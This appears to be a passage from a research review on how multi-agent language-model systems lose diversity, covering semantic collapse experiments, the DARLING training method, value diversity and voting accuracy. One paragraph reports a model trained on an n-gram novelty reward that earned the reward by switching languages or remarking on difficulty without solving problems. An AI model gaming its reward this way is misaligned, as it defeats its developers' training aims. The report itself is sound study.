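*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. The researchers let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. Each agent's prompt included recent messages and older ones retrieved from its memory. They ran the experiment three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

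Kong and colleagues measured wording and ideas separately. For wording, they counted how many different words the agents had used, and this number kept rising. For ideas, they compared the embedding of each ten-round stretch with that of the first ten rounds. The average distance was only 0.19 in the second half of the conversations.

Discussions among people moved further from their opening than discussions among agents. The researchers gave six discussion questions from Reddit to groups of three agents, then compared equal amounts of text from the Reddit threads and the agents' discussions. The average distance from the opening was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for agents. The Reddit threads had more participants than the agent groups, but adjusting for this reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.13.

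"Collapse" may be too strong a word. On a Vendi score scaled to run from 0.1 to 1, variety fell only from 0.716 in the first third of the conversations to 0.696 in the last. A separate analysis of word counts found a larger change: the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 to 1.6. The best-supported finding is that the conversations stayed close to where they began.

Agents don't seem to need contact with each other for their ideas to level off. A single agent's ideas did so in much the same way when it continued from its own earlier text. Kong and colleagues suggest that a model picks up whatever has been common in the conversation so far and repeats it, making it more common still. They note that 92% of the words that dominated early on were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rare ones. This is weak evidence, because common words outlast rare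 ones in almost any long text. Their finding that parts of one small model retrieve and promote earlier continuations is more direct evidence.

### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in 200-round conversations with three runs per condition:

- To change how the model drew its words, they varied the temperature and the length limit, and tried a method that avoids recent content.
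- To change what the agents read, they rewrote the prompts and personas, removed the memory or chose more varied memories, and inserted unrelated text every 30 rounds.
- To change the group, they varied its size, mixed models and used other software to run the conversation.
- To change the model itself, they used versions with fewer safety restrictions, altered its internal activity to make it less agreeable, and trained it to be different.

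None of these reliably produced more varied ideas in coherent text, and some made the text meaningless. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4's text about 36 times as many different words but cut its average distance from the opening from 0.15 to 0.02, perhaps because an embedding model gives similar embeddings to all nearly random text. Training for difference instead raised the distance between runs, because each run ended up repeating its own kind of nonsense.

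However, three runs are too few to rule out useful effects. An instruction to be diverse moved conversations further from their openings in all four models tested. For GPT-4-mini, the average distance rose from about 0.12 to 0.21, but the researchers couldn't distinguish even this increase from chance. The instruction didn't move separate conversations further apart, and for three of the models it brought them slightly closer together. Schaeffer and colleagues' reworded prompts similarly spread out each model's answers without moving the models' averages apart.

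Detailed personas didn't help either. Giving each agent the biography of a well-known scholar reduced both kinds of variety for GPT-5.6 Luna and showed no clear benefit for GPT-4-mini.

### Why some remedies seem to work and others don't

The results disagree partly because the settings differ. Verbalized sampling and Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts produced more varied ideas in answers to a single request, where the model had little of its own earlier text to draw on. In Kong and colleagues' closed loop, every new message joined a growing record of earlier ones. A prompt that makes answers to a single request more varied may do little for an agent that has been reading the same conversation for 200 rounds.

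Agents on a forum are in between, because they read one another's posts but some also bring in news, documents or problems from their owners. The unrelated passages that Kong and colleagues inserted are a poor substitute for such material, because the agents had no reason to use them and the software didn't store them in memory.

The measures also differ. Chen and colleagues compared finished proposals from separate discussions, while Kong and colleagues measured how far a single conversation moved from its opening, using one embedding of all the agents' messages from ten rounds. Three agents with very different views could therefore score low if each kept repeating its own view, because the average of the three would hardly move.

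That can't explain the whole conflict over mixing models. Kong and colleagues also compared separate conversations with one another, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues did. Their mixture of GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 scored lower for diversity on this comparison than the single-model groups, though its score came from only three conversations. Mixing may help more when the agents have a topic and must produce something, or the choice of models may matter more than whether they are mixed.

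Mixing different models probably increases diversity more in wording and style. Even after 800 rounds, a simple classifier could identify which of five models was talking with 99% accuracy.

### Rewarding difference in training

Post-training often narrows a model's answers, so developers could try to change what it rewards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed a method called DARLING for this purpose. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each. A classifier then judges which answers mean the same thing. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that it doesn't duplicate, and its reward is:

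reward = quality × difference

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the same pun about bugs. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its difference score is 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, multiplying quality by difference gives rewards of 0.6 for the bug jokes and 0.7 for the others. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so the model learns to tell the bug joke less often. It would have learned to tell the bug joke more often if the reward were quality alone.

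Multiplying the scores also keeps the reward for nonsense close to zero, however unusual it is. Kong and colleagues rewarded distance without scoring quality separately, which may be why their training ended in gibberish.

The researchers compared DARLING with the same kind of training on quality alone. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The other figure is the average number of answers with different meanings per prompt.

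| Training | Llama 8B: win rate | Llama 8B: different answers | Llama 70B: win rate | Llama 70B: different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING mainly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model, but it added some variety to the larger one. Before training, the larger model was asked four times for one website to try first for a leather wallet, and it answered Amazon every time. After training, it answered Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. If thousands of shopping agents ran on the trained model instead of the original, they would spread their owners' money over more shops.

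Some of DARLING's improvement came from leaving out a rescaling step that the quality-only training used. Removing only that step from the quality-only training raised the smaller model's win rate to 52.6%, so the reward for difference accounts for less than half of the gain in quality. The large gain in variety needed both changes, since the number of different answers was only 2.28 without the new reward and 3.35 without the change in rescaling.

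Li and colleagues found little sign that DARLING lowered response quality. On a set of difficult requests, the smaller model's win rate was 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with quality-only training, a difference within the margins of error.

The reward has to measure meaning, not just words. When training rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead, the smaller Llama model gave only 3.59 different answers. On mathematics problems, a model trained this way often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and it solved slightly fewer problems than a model trained only for quality.

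Training with DARLING also made copies of Qwen3 4B less likely to all fail on the same competition mathematics problem. The model solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt, up from 23.4% with quality-only training, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. The extra correct solutions help only if something can identify them, such as a program that checks each solution, because one correct answer among 128 will usually lose a vote.

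DARLING makes copies of one model less alike. It doesn't give models from two companies different preferences, and the researchers didn't test long conversations between the trained models.

### Diversity of values

The agents in a population can also have values that are too similar. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this across the whole group. Checking each agent separately would miss the problem, because an agent playing a Brazilian and one playing a Norwegian may each give plausible answers for their country, yet differ from each other less than real Brazilians and Norwegians do.

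The paper tested 18 systems in which agents representing different cultures all ran on a single model. None was as diverse as people. The most diverse system scored 36.1, 18% below the human score of 44.1.

A wider range of values isn't always better for the group. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulated communities of agents and found that emphasising some values made a community more stable, while emphasising others made it less stable. The effect of changing the share of agents that held a value also depended on the value. An owner has a reason to match the public's range of values if the agents are meant to represent the public, but may not if they are meant to run a warehouse.

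### When variety costs too much

Variety is a poor goal when a question has one right answer. If a model gives the correct dose of a medicine 95% of the time, making its answers more varied will mostly add wrong doses. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that in physics, forcing agents to differ may lead them to invent things. For such questions, an owner needs agents whose errors are less correlated, and giving them different information or a different method of checking may achieve that better than asking them to be original. Another approach is to leave the agents alone and change how the group decides. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, proposes a consensus method that takes the agents' diversity into account.

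Mixing in other models can also cost more accuracy than it gains. Suppose three copies of a model answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and they always make the same mistakes. Their vote is right 90% of the time too. An owner replaces two of them with weaker models, each right with probability q. If all three now err independently, the vote is right with probability:

0.9 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.1 × q²

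This comes to 93% if q is 0.8, exactly 90% if q is 0.75, and 87% if q is 0.7. So even with fully independent errors, the weaker models must be right more than 75% of the time for the exchange to be worthwhile.

Models from different laboratories don't make fully independent errors, so in practice the replacements would need to be better than that. If the two weaker models always made the same mistakes as each other, they would outvote the stronger one whenever they were wrong, and the group would be only as accurate as they are.
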